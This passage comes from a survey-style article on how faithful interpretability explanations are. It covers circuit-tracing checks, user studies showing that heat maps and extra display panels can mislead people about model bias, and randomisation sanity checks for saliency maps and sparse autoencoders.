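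The researchers also ran two broader tests. In the first, they switched off every feature in turn on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs were fairly good at predicting which effects would be larger. In the second, they made the same changes to the corrected substitute and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical), but the differences grew over subsequent layers, so short paths in a diagram deserve more trust than long ones.

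*DifFRACT* (2026) applies the approach to an image generator. It also tested its graphs on the original model and reports accuracy comparable to earlier work on language models. However, all 86 of the outputs and features it tried to explain came from its own case studies, so they may not be typical.

### Different substitutes, different diagrams

Another check on a diagram is whether other researchers find the same mechanism with different tools. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies using the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features, and got similar results. This makes it less likely that the substitute created the mechanism. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* tested circuit tracing on how GPT-2 compares numbers, which researchers had already studied. The results were broadly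 supportive, with hints that the substitute may divide up the computation differently.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes an experiment on a small artificial model whose workings were known. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the model's behaviour, but replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step effects.

Suppose a model computes $u$ in one layer and uses it to compute $v$ in the next. A per-layer transcoder needs a separate feature for each, but in a cross-layer transcoder one early feature can produce both directly. Training penalises active features, so it can favour the single feature, and the diagram then omits the link from $u$ to $v$.

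Ameisen and colleagues had already noted something similar with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The per-layer graph had a path of seven links made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer graph showed these features only in the first layer. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforced each other across layers, which the cross-layer graph cannot show. They accept that this makes the cross-layer graph unfaithful if the original model also reinforces features this way. In return, the shorter paths are easier to read and less likely to break because one feature is missing.

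It is unclear how often this matters in practice. The critical study came from a one-week project, and its longer version calls the evidence from real language models preliminary. Still, the two kinds of transcoder sometimes implied sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. Researchers could diagram the same prompt with each kind and treat any step that appears in only one diagram as uncertain. They could then suppress that step in the original model to see whether the answer depends on it. *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (Lin, 2025) reports that Neuronpedia's graph interface now supports such interventions, so readers can run some of these tests themselves.

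## What readers conclude from explanation displays

Most people who see an explanation display use it to decide whether the model is right, whether it is fair and whether to follow its advice. They will never test the explanation by changing the model's activations. Researchers have compared these decisions across displays and found that people can form false beliefs about a model even when everything on the screen is accurate.

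### Judging a network by its heat maps

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether people could tell from heat maps what a network relied on. They trained image networks on photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers, each with a caption written into the image. A network could learn to use the object, the caption or both. To see which mattered more, they tested the networks on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network was relying mainly on the picture.

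They then showed 50 people recruited online heat maps from two networks, one trained with captions that were always correct and one with captions replaced by random words. Each person completed six tasks on one network, covering the three categories and two kinds of map (integrated gradients and SmoothGrad). In each task, they saw four photographs with their maps, rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and rated their own confidence.

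People correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With 300 answers, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so they may have learned nothing from the maps. They were about as likely to be highly confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants in Labarta and colleagues' study were also far more confident than their accuracy justified.

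For taxis, both networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, but people who saw maps from the network trained on correct captions thought it relied more on the caption. They may have compared the brightness of the two regions and ignored their areas. Suppose a caption covers 2,000 pixels with an average attribution of 5, and the rest of the photograph covers 48,000 pixels with an average of 0.5. The caption is ten times brighter on the map, but its attributions total 10,000, while the picture's total 24,000.

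It is also possible that people read the maps correctly but the maps were wrong. The experiment can't fully separate this explanation from careless reading. However, whenever one kind of map led people to the right answer, the other kind did not, so careless reading is unlikely to be the whole problem.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found a small benefit from heat maps. Its 64 participants, who all had technical backgrounds, predicted whether an image network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs. For each new photograph, they could study 12 similar ones and the network's answers. Half of the participants also saw heat maps for the 12 similar photographs.

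Participants with heat maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without. That difference amounts to less than one photograph out of 14, and the evidence for it is modest (p = 0.045). Both groups were about equally confident.

An accuracy of 60.7% is lower than the 71% someone would have scored by always predicting that the network would detect an animal. The network correctly detected the animal in six of the 14 photographs, missed it in four and detected an animal that was not there in the other four, so that prediction would have been right for 10. Participants did not know these proportions, but the network had also detected the animal in nine of every 12 examples they studied.

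People were especially poor at predicting the network's mistakes. Across both groups, they correctly predicted 79.4% of the correct detections, 46.9% of the false detections and 36.7% of the missed animals. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the two kinds of mistake, 49.2% and 43.8%, which are consistent with the overall score of the group that saw heat maps. If these figures refer to that group, the group without heat maps must have scored about 45% and 30%, and nearly all of the benefit came from photographs the network got wrong. The researchers caution that they did not design the study to compare these outcomes.

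The maps also affected which features people thought the network used. People who saw maps were more likely to mention an animal's legs, tail or outline, and less likely to mention colour or background. A heat map can highlight a leg, but it has no obvious way to show that the whole photograph was too dark. People may therefore overlook causes that have no particular location.

Heat maps seem more useful when a fault is simple and visible. The same paper describes an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), who deliberately trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Seeing explanations of its mistakes rightly reduced people's trust in it.

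### Trust junk

In *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, Wall, Matzen and colleagues use the term *trust junk* for a visualisation that increases trust in a model but has no meaningful connection with the model or its data. A respected organisation's logo on a chart is one example. The term is modelled on "chart junk", which means decoration that gets in the way of the data.

Wall and colleagues reviewed 65 papers and identified nine common claims about what makes people trust AI systems, such as high accuracy, more views of the data and an attractive design. They compare these factors to knobs that a designer can turn up too far, deliberately or by accident. They describe an experiment in which explanations with no additional information raised trust as much as informative ones, but they did no experiment themselves. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* reports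 that Lai and Tan (2019) increased people's trust in a text classifier by highlighting words, even when they chose the words at random.

Correll, Havens and Nourani tested the idea with a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. The model is a single rule rather than a neural network, and it predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. The researchers randomly assigned 83 people to one of three displays.

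- The *baseline* display gave the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and some background on the model, including the prestigious university where its developers worked.
- The *model* display added statistics about the model's accuracy.
- The *everything* display also added charts comparing the candidate's scores with other people's, and short profiles of three similar candidates.

All of the added information was accurate, so the researchers are using "trust junk" a little more broadly than Wall and colleagues do. None of it showed that the model used only race and gender. The display listed every feature in the data, which implied that the model used them all. The profiles of similar candidates gave their actual exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model would fail every Black man.

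Each person judged whether eight candidates would pass. People with the everything display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, a difference of about one candidate in eight. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for people with the baseline display. People with the model display averaged 20.1, which was not significantly different from either.

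### Why 93.7% accuracy was misleading

The display correctly gave the model's accuracy as 93.7%, but a model that predicted a pass for every candidate would have been more accurate, because 94.8% of them passed.

The dataset covers about 20,000 candidates. Predicting that everyone passes gives about 1,040 wrong answers, while the discriminatory rule gives about 1,260. The two rules differ only for Black men, whom the discriminatory rule predicts will fail. It gains a correct answer for each Black man who failed and loses one for each who passed. Since it makes about 220 more mistakes, about 220 more Black men passed than failed, so the model was wrong about most of the people it predicted would fail.

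An accuracy figure needs a comparison, just as an attribution needs a reference input. People would have known that the model was useless, though not that it was discriminatory, if a caption had read "93.7%, compared with 94.8% for predicting that everyone passes".

### Did the extra panels make the model seem fair?

The evidence on fairness is weaker than the evidence on agreement and trust. The researchers asked four questions about fairness, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The display made no significant difference to ratings of gender bias (p = 0.48), overall bias (p = 0.16) or overall ethics (p = 0.13).

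The choice of display did make a significant difference to ratings of fairness across race (p = 0.035). The average was 3.9 with the baseline display and 4.8 with each of the other two. But a standard correction for asking four questions would require a p-value below 0.0125. Ratings also didn't rise steadily with added detail, since the everything display scored no higher than the model display.

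The other three averages differed in the same direction, and a moderate effect could be missed with groups of only 27 or 28 people. The written answers also give some support. In the baseline group, 12 of the 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Across all three groups, only three people partly identified what the model used, and nobody identified it fully.

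The everything display added several panels at once, so the study can't show which of them increased agreement. The study also didn't include a display with a relevant explanation, such as a chart showing that only race and gender affected the prediction.

### Showing how much each feature counted

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* tested displays that showed the influence of a discriminatory feature. Its 818 participants were mostly non-experts. They saw seven cases from a model that uses age, education, occupation, working hours and sex to recommend whether to give someone a loan. Six cases each showed one applicant. The seventh compared a man and a woman who were otherwise identical, only one of whom got the loan. The main model was a collection of decision trees, not a neural network.

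The first part of the study compared six existing displays, with about 73 people for each.

| Display | What it shows | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | A bar for each feature, with the output probability | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | Shapley values as a staircase of bars | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | The same values joined into one bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
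| ELI5 | A coloured table of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profile | A curve of how the output changes with each feature | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | An if-then rule, with examples | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The two SHAP displays show identical numbers, yet people reported more bias and less trust with the single bar than with the staircase. The paper doesn't report whether the difference between the two displays is significant. Overall, people who understood the model better tended to trust it less (correlation of −0.28). A further analysis suggested that this was mainly because they saw more bias in it.

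People were not very good at judging their own understanding. Their judgments correlated with their scores at 0.33, which accounts for only about 11% of the variation in scores.

Three controlled experiments then changed the display or the model. The table gives each effect in standard deviations.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add printed values to the ceteris-paribus curves | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
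| Replace the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Add curves to a combined display, compared with a version without axes | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the first experiment, people could point at a curve to see the model's output and the feature's contribution as numbers. If the scores were normally distributed, an effect of 0.68 would mean that a randomly chosen person who could see these numbers scored higher than one who couldn't about 68% of the time. For perceived bias, the figure would be 56%, close to an even chance.

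The gain in comprehension comes partly from the test's questions. Participants had to say which feature mattered most and which ones pushed the model towards its decision, and the printed numbers practically gave them the answers. The result shows that people use the numbers, but not that they understood the model more deeply.

The smaller effects may also be less certain than they look. The paper reports p-values below 0.001 for all three effects of the printed numbers, but with two groups of about 75 people, an effect of 0.22 would normally give a p-value of around 0.18. The tests may have counted each person's answers to the seven cases separately, which would overstate the evidence because one person's answers tend to be alike.

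The second experiment suggests that people were responding at least partly to the model's actual bias. In a test set, the original model had recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Replacing it with a model constrained to treat the groups similarly reduced perceived bias and raised trust. But perceived bias fell by only a third of a standard deviation, even though the change in the model was very large. Some people called even the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age.

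Trust was more strongly related to people's own interests than to any of the displays. People trusted the model much more when they thought it would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them one (an effect of 1.26). This is a correlation, since the researchers did not assign people to those beliefs. The result suggests that people who benefit from a model may need a clearer warning about its faults.

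### Relevant detail and the amount of detail

The results of the bar exam and loan studies seem to conflict, because adding information increased trust in a discriminatory model in one study and reduced it in the other.

The most likely reason is that only the loan study added information people could use to look for discrimination. Its printed values showed how much the applicant's sex counted towards the decision. The extra panels in the bar exam study described the candidate, the data and the model's overall accuracy, but not the influence of race or gender.

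This can't be the full explanation. In the third loan experiment, the added curves showed how the output would change if a feature such as sex changed. That information is relevant to discrimination, but people perceived less bias with the curves than with the simpler display. They had to point at each feature to see its curve, and the extra material may have drawn attention away from the main chart. The simpler display also had no axes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the curves.

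Relevant information therefore seems to help when people notice it and can read it easily. A direct test would vary relevance and amount separately. One group would see only a chart of how much race and gender counted, and another would see the same chart among many irrelevant panels. If the second group trusted the model more, that would show that clutter is harmful even when the important fact is on the screen.

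People sometimes place more trust in a display with less detail. Wall and colleagues describe a study of COVID-19 forecasts in which people most trusted displays with little information, such as a single line with no uncertainty shown, but predicted the trend in deaths poorly when using them. A designer who measured only trust would have chosen the wrong chart in that study and the most cluttered one in the bar exam study.

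### Bias through a proxy

In the loan study, anyone worried about discrimination could look for the word "sex". Models can also discriminate through a *proxy*, a feature correlated with a protected characteristic such as gender or race. A chart may correctly show the influence of the proxy, but people won't recognise it as discrimination unless they know about the correlation.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues compared the two situations in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024). Their 350 participants judged whether applicants would repay small loans on time. The applicants came from real loan data, but the researchers assigned each one an invented gender and made women less likely to repay on time. Some participants saw a model that used gender directly, while others saw one that used the applicant's university, with women's colleges as the proxy for gender.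 Both models were logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of features into a probability.

In the first round, each participant judged ten applicants. Every participant saw the model's prediction for each applicant, and some groups also saw a bar chart of how much each feature counted toward that prediction. The model predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men. The women's rate was therefore two-thirds of the men's, below the four-fifths threshold that US anti-discrimination law uses as a warning sign.

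Charts that showed gender helped people see that the model was unfair, but charts that showed the university instead did not significantly change how fair people thought the model was. Both kinds of chart led people to accept fewer women, and neither significantly changed the acceptance rate for men.

People who recognised that the model using gender was unfair still made less fair decisions with the charts than without them. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people justify the model's predictions. One participant who saw the university charts wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". The chart had correctly shown that the college counted against her, but the idea that it wasn't a good college came from the participant.

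The charts also made people's decisions slightly more accurate, because the researchers had built the link between gender and repayment into the data. Following the model more closely therefore made decisions more accurate and less fair in this experiment. People's decisions remained fairer than the model's in every condition.

Before the second round of ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths test. They also told some participants with the university model which colleges were associated with women.

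| Model and display | What the researchers disclosed | Recognised more unfairness? | Decided more fairly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, without charts | The model's bias | No | No |
| Gender, with charts | The model's bias | No | More women accepted, but no significant change in the ratio |
| University, without charts | The bias and the college link | Yes | No |
| University, with charts | The bias and the college link | Yes | Yes |

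Knowing about the college link made the university charts much more useful. However, people with both the charts and the disclosures did not make significantly fairer decisions than people with neither. The disclosures seem to have mainly undone the harm from the charts, so adding an explanation and a warning may not lead to fairer decisions than adding nothing.

The proxy was also easy to describe. The researchers created the link themselves and made sure no other feature on display was strongly related to gender. In real data, a model can combine many weak proxies, such as occupation, postcode and spending habits. A short warning could not explain them all, and each bar might look harmless on its own.

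### Liking a display and benefiting from it

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tested a display of a language model's internal state. Eighty people wrote instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support, then chatted with it for up to ten minutes. Before chatting, 42 of them saw a circular chart of the chatbot's predicted personality, with a wedge for each of 16 traits, such as "empathetic" or "sycophantic". The others saw only definitions of the traits.

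To make the chart, the researchers first found a direction in the model's activations for each trait. They averaged the activations for responses that showed the trait and subtracted the average for responses that showed its opposite. If $\mathbf{b}$ is that direction and $\mathbf{a}$ is the list of activations at the end of a person's instructions, the score is

$$s = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

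which measures how far the activations extend along the direction. They then divided each score by the highest value they had obtained for that trait. Two wedges of the same length therefore mean that both traits reached the same fraction of their own maximum, even if one had a much larger score.

People rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05. But they wrote about as many versions of their instructions as the control group, an average of 1.64 compared with 1.58. The two groups' finished chatbots scored about the same on every trait, and the people who had the chart felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour.

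Participants who saw the chart reported more trust in the chatbot afterwards than those who did not (5.60 compared with 5.13, an effect of 0.46, p = 0.042). The paper attributes this to the chart, but the evidence is weak. Trust in the chart group was already somewhat higher at the start, though not significantly, and the change from before to after did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). The difference in final trust was also the only significant result among ten comparisons of the questionnaire answers.

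If the chart did increase trust, it is unclear whether that trust was justified. The researchers had tested the scores on artificial instructions written to express each trait at five levels. The level explained between 73% and 90% of the variation in the scores for the five best-measured pairs of traits, but only 34% for "hallucinatory" and its opposite, "truthful". The wedges for these two traits looked like the others, so people could not tell that these scores were less reliable.

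The study also found that people misjudged 11 of 15 traits, which the researchers take as evidence that such tools are needed. But the researchers compared people's predictions with the chart's scores rather than the chatbot's behavior, so some of the apparent mistakes could be faults in the scores.

The task may have been too easy for the chart to help, since most sensible instructions produce an acceptable supportive chatbot. Several people also said that ten minutes was too short. People might use the chart more if they had to remove a particular fault or had weeks to work with it. The high ratings show that people enjoyed the display, but a designer who collected only ratings would have called it a success.

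### How far the findings apply

The studies differ a good deal in what they asked people to do.

| Study | Participants | Model | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 50 online workers | Image networks | Rate the importance of picture and caption |
| *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* | 64 people with technical backgrounds | Image network | Predict outputs for 14 photographs |
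| Correll, Havens and Nourani | 83 online participants | Rule based on race and gender | Judge eight exam candidates |
| *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* | 818 online participants, mostly non-experts | Mostly decision trees | Answer questions about seven loan cases |
| Goyal and colleagues | 350 online participants | Logistic regression | Judge 20 loan applicants |
| Karny and colleagues | 80 online participants | Small language model | Design a chatbot and chat with it |

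All the evidence about discrimination comes from models of tabular data, where each feature has a name and a chart can list them all. Photographs have no named feature for sex or race, and printing every attribution value would hardly help with a heat map of 50,000 pixels. The benefit of explicit values may therefore not carry over to image networks.

Most of the participants were lay people doing a short task with nothing at stake for the applicants. A loan officer would see many more cases and might notice a pattern, but could also come to rely on the model. None of these studies followed people long enough to find out whether either happens.

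Researchers also measured different things and called them all trust. The loan study with 818 people relied on questionnaires about trust and perceived bias. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, the charts made people more aware of unfairness but made their decisions less fair, so a questionnaire alone would have misrepresented the effect. Even agreement with a model is hard to interpret without knowing when the model is right. Zhao and colleagues' participants judged only whether a heat map fitted an object, which is an even weaker test of whether they understood how the network works.

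Expertise may not be enough to prevent these mistakes. Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use explanation tools. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* cites evidence that practitioners can misunderstand and over-trust explanation displays, and mistakenly dismiss suspicious results. A developer who dismisses a warning sign may release a faulty model to others, so experts' misreadings could do more harm than the public's.

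## Tests that randomise the model or remove parts of the input

Neither lay people nor specialists can reliably tell from a heat map what a network is doing, so researchers have looked for tests that need no human judge. Most of these tests alter the network or its input and measure what changes. Randomising the network's weights should change the heat map if the map reflects what the network learned. Similarly, removing the pixels that are brightest in the heat map should change the network's output if it relied on them.

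### Replacing trained weights with random ones

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers, recomputing the heat map for the same image and measuring how similar the two maps are. If they are nearly the same, the map can't help anyone find faults in the trained network, because a network that had learned nothing would produce nearly the same one.

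The experiments randomised the weights in two ways. *Cascading randomisation* started at the output and worked back one layer or block at a time until no trained weights were left, which took 17 stages for Inception v3, a large photograph classifier. *Independent randomisation* changed a single layer and left the others trained, to show which layers a map depends on. The two procedures gave matching results.

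The methods tested included Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time the gradient passes back through a ReLU. People tend to like its crisp maps. Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail to a Grad-CAM map by multiplying it by a Guided Backprop map.

| Method | What happened to the map |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed |
| Guided Backprop | Hardly changed, even with every weight random |
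| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed, even with every weight random |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Looked similar, but the signs were scrambled |

One example used a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its Guided Backprop map looked almost identical to the map for the same network with all its weights randomised, and a doctor could have found either map convincing.

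The Guided Backprop maps also looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. A small example shows how even a random network can produce outlines. Suppose a network slides one 3-by-3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. Each pixel feeds into nine of these ReLU units, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to the active ones. In an evenly coloured patch, the units are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. At an edge, some units can be active while others are not, which changes the gradient there and makes the edge visible in the map even though the weights are random.

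In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on the shuffled data. These networks memorised more than 95% of the false labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed from those of networks trained on the true labels. Guided Backprop, however, still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and the digit was still visible with gradient times input and integrated gradients. An analyst could easily have taken these maps for evidence that the network had learned to read digits.

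### Signed and absolute values

Gradient times input and integrated gradients pass or fail the randomisation test depending on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the values. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar as the researchers randomised the network, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks. With signed values, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

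This is what one would expect from multiplying an input by random numbers. Take four pixels with values 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and suppose a coin toss decides whether each gradient is +1 or −1. With absolute values, the map is always 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, so any two maps have a rank correlation of 1. With signs, the correlation between two maps can be anything from −1 to 1, but it averages exactly zero. (Reversing all the signs in one map reverses its ranking, so every positive correlation has a matching negative one.)

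Sundararajan and Taly (2018) made this objection soon after the original results, arguing that integrated gradients passes the test if the signs of the attributions are kept. Both verdicts seem right, but for different displays. A two-colour display that shows the signs depends on the trained weights, while one that drops them mostly shows the photograph.

### How the similarity measure affects the result

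Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps with SSIM, the structural similarity index, which engineers use to measure how alike two images look. It works on small patches. For two patches from the same position in two maps, it is the product of a term for brightness and a term for pattern:

$$\text{brightness} = \frac{k_1 + 2\bar a\,\bar b}{k_1 + \bar a^2 + \bar b^2}, \qquad \text{pattern} = \frac{k_2 + 2c}{k_2 + v_a + v_b}$$

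where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages of the two patches, $v_a$ and $v_b$ are their variances, $c$ is their covariance, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) points out that noise does very well on a test that rewards a low SSIM. Suppose two patches of unrelated noise have the same average, so that the brightness term is 1, and each has a variance of 0.04. Their covariance is about zero, so if $k_2$ is 0.001 the score is 0.001/0.081, or about 0.01. A method that coloured pixels at random would therefore get close to the best possible result.

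Gradients in deep ReLU networks are known to resemble noise, so a low SSIM between gradients from before and after randomisation can't show whether they depend on the trained weights or are only noisy.

Smooth maps can get a high SSIM score even when they are unrelated. If two unrelated patches each have a variance of only 0.0001, the score is 0.001/0.0012, or about 0.83. This may be why Grad-CAM's SSIM scores for Inception v3 were among the highest, along with those of the two methods that failed, although Adebayo and colleagues say Grad-CAM passed. Its maps vary little within a small patch because software enlarges them from a coarse grid.

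### Whether the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images can make a good method fail the randomisation test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight it, and a random network may also respond mostly to it. The two maps will then be alike even if the method describes both networks correctly. Ordinary photographs pose a milder version of the problem because many show one centred object.

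They therefore designed tasks in which the trained network has to ignore something that a random network would respond to.

- *Missing halves.* They deleted the bottom half of half the digit images and trained a network to tell whether an image was complete.
- *Added shapes.* They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit image. One network learned to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
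- *Pairs of photographs.* They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group of five categories. It was right about 77% of the time.

On all three tasks, Guided Backprop gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. In the espresso example, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's map highlighted both pictures. The plain gradient did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer one method to the other.

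The study covers only two methods and shows the differences with example maps instead of similarity scores. Still, one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop maps never depend on the trained weights. The counterexample doesn't make the method safe for a doctor to use on the bone X-rays, because for those images and that task the map looked the same whether or not the network had learned anything.

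### What survives in a randomised network

Binder and colleagues began with a contradiction between two kinds of test. Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution, do badly when researchers randomise weights. Binder and colleagues then tried covering up parts of the image. For 1,000 photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions one after another with a blurred copy and recorded how fast the network's output fell. Guided Backprop and LRP now clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. (Several of the researchers had helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome.)

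Besides the problem with noise, they explain the gap by showing that a network with random upper layers still has a lot in common with the original. In their example of a man holding a fish by a lake, the outline of the fish stayed bright and the water stayed dark after they randomised everything above layer 12. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of the lake, no later layer can respond to it either, whatever its weights, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation.

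Strong activations also tend to keep their influence after the weights are randomised. Suppose a unit with random weights receives ten activations of 10 and ten activations of 1. When the large activations together raise the unit's input, the small ones raise it by at least as much only about 3% of the time. The regions that produced the large activations are therefore likely to dominate the map both before and after randomisation.

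Some networks also have *skip connections*, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. Suppose a category's score is 10, of which 8 comes through the skip connection and 2 through the layer's weights. If random weights change the 2 to −1, the score is still 7, and the part of the map that accounts for the 8 should not change. Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, which has skip connections. The category scores before and after were strongly correlated, and the LRP map barely changed.

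A larger change in the map therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better method, and adding noise can make the change larger. Binder and colleagues accept the original idea that changing the weights should affect the explanation, but they recommend using the test only to check whether it does, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Revised randomisation tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways.

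Their *smooth* version averages the maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, so that a method gains less from producing noisy maps. It also randomises the lower layers first. Averaging made gradient-based methods look worse, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts, and barely affected Guided Backprop. The largest gap between methods shrank a little, from 0.38 to 0.34 for one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 for another.

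Their *efficient* version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map for the random network, and $p_i$ is the share of attributions in bin $i$ of a histogram. If the original attributions are split equally between two bins, $\xi$ is ln 2, or 0.69. If the random network's attributions are spread evenly over four bins, $\xi$ is 1.39 and $q$ is 1. Random attributions are equally complex for both networks, so they should score about zero.

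This removes the advantage of noise, but a histogram ignores position. If randomisation moved all the bright pixels from a dog to the sky without changing their values, $q$ would be zero even though the map would now highlight the sky instead of the dog.

The two versions gave very different rankings. Guided Backprop ranked below the gradient methods on the original test but above them on the efficient version. Random attributions scored lower on the efficient version than on the original, as they should, but in some settings they beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of LRP by a small margin.

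Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable each test is. A reliable test should give similar results after a trivial disturbance to the images or the network and different results after a severe one. They scored the tests from 0 to 1 in 16 combinations of network, image collection and attribution methods. The original test never scored best, but the average gains over it were small, with 0.61 for the original, 0.62 for the smooth version and 0.65 for the efficient one. Many of the individual differences were within the margin of error. The results of all ten attribution methods in the study changed at least somewhat when the weights did, so all ten methods passed the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues recommend.

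### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Randomising the model can also show whether a set of labelled units reflects anything the model learned. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions in BERT produce top examples as coherent as those of real neurons, but their BERT was fully trained. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised a language model and then trained sparse autoencoders on its activations.

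They used the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, in five versions.

| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised | All weights, keeping the average and spread of each weight table |
| Re-randomised except for words | The same, but keeping the learned vectors for words and word fragments |
| Step 0 | Used the weights from before training began |
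| Control | Kept the trained weights, but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared |

The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model describe them. They then gave the model texts with certain tokens marked, and it used the description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones on which the feature was active. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

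For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. On other common quality measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the activations, the random versions were also much closer to the trained model than to the control. The gap between trained and random models was wider for small models, which agrees with an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues in which description scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

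The control's poor result shows that the scoring isn't simply lenient. The random model probably scores high because it still receives a consistent vector for each token. An autoencoder can find a direction that is active on "banana", and the describing model will accurately label it "the word banana", but this description doesn't capture anything the random model learned.

Heap and colleagues found one measure that did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. For every feature, they used entropy to measure how widely its total activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that is active only on "banana" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, the average rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it stayed low. The researchers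 caution that entropy doesn't measure abstractness directly. The control's features, for example, had high entropy without representing anything.

They recommend routinely including a random model for comparison. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later examined whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines.

### What a random network can rule out

If a random network gives the same heat map or score as a trained one, that map or score is not evidence of anything the trained network learned. For example, if a trained network has a feature score of 0.80 and random networks average 0.78, training accounts for only 0.02 of the score.

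A single random network is a weak comparison, since its score depends partly on luck. A researcher could instead score 19 networks with different random weights. If training made no difference, the trained network would rank first among the 20 networks only 5% of the time. Randomisation tests in statistics use the same logic, and Adebayo and colleagues based their tests on them.

Matching scores for a trained and a random network do not show that the explanations of the trained one are wrong. An average can hide a minority of features that only training could have produced, and Heap and colleagues say that some features clearly come from learned computation. A random network's architecture alone also makes it respond to edges and repeated words, so an explanation that shows those responses may be faithful to both networks.

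A difference between the maps for the trained and randomised networks also does not show that an explanation is faithful. A method could use the network's weights to seed a random-number generator and colour the pixels with the results. Any change in the weights would produce a completely new map, so the method would pass the test, although its maps would never show which pixels mattered.

### Deletion and insertion

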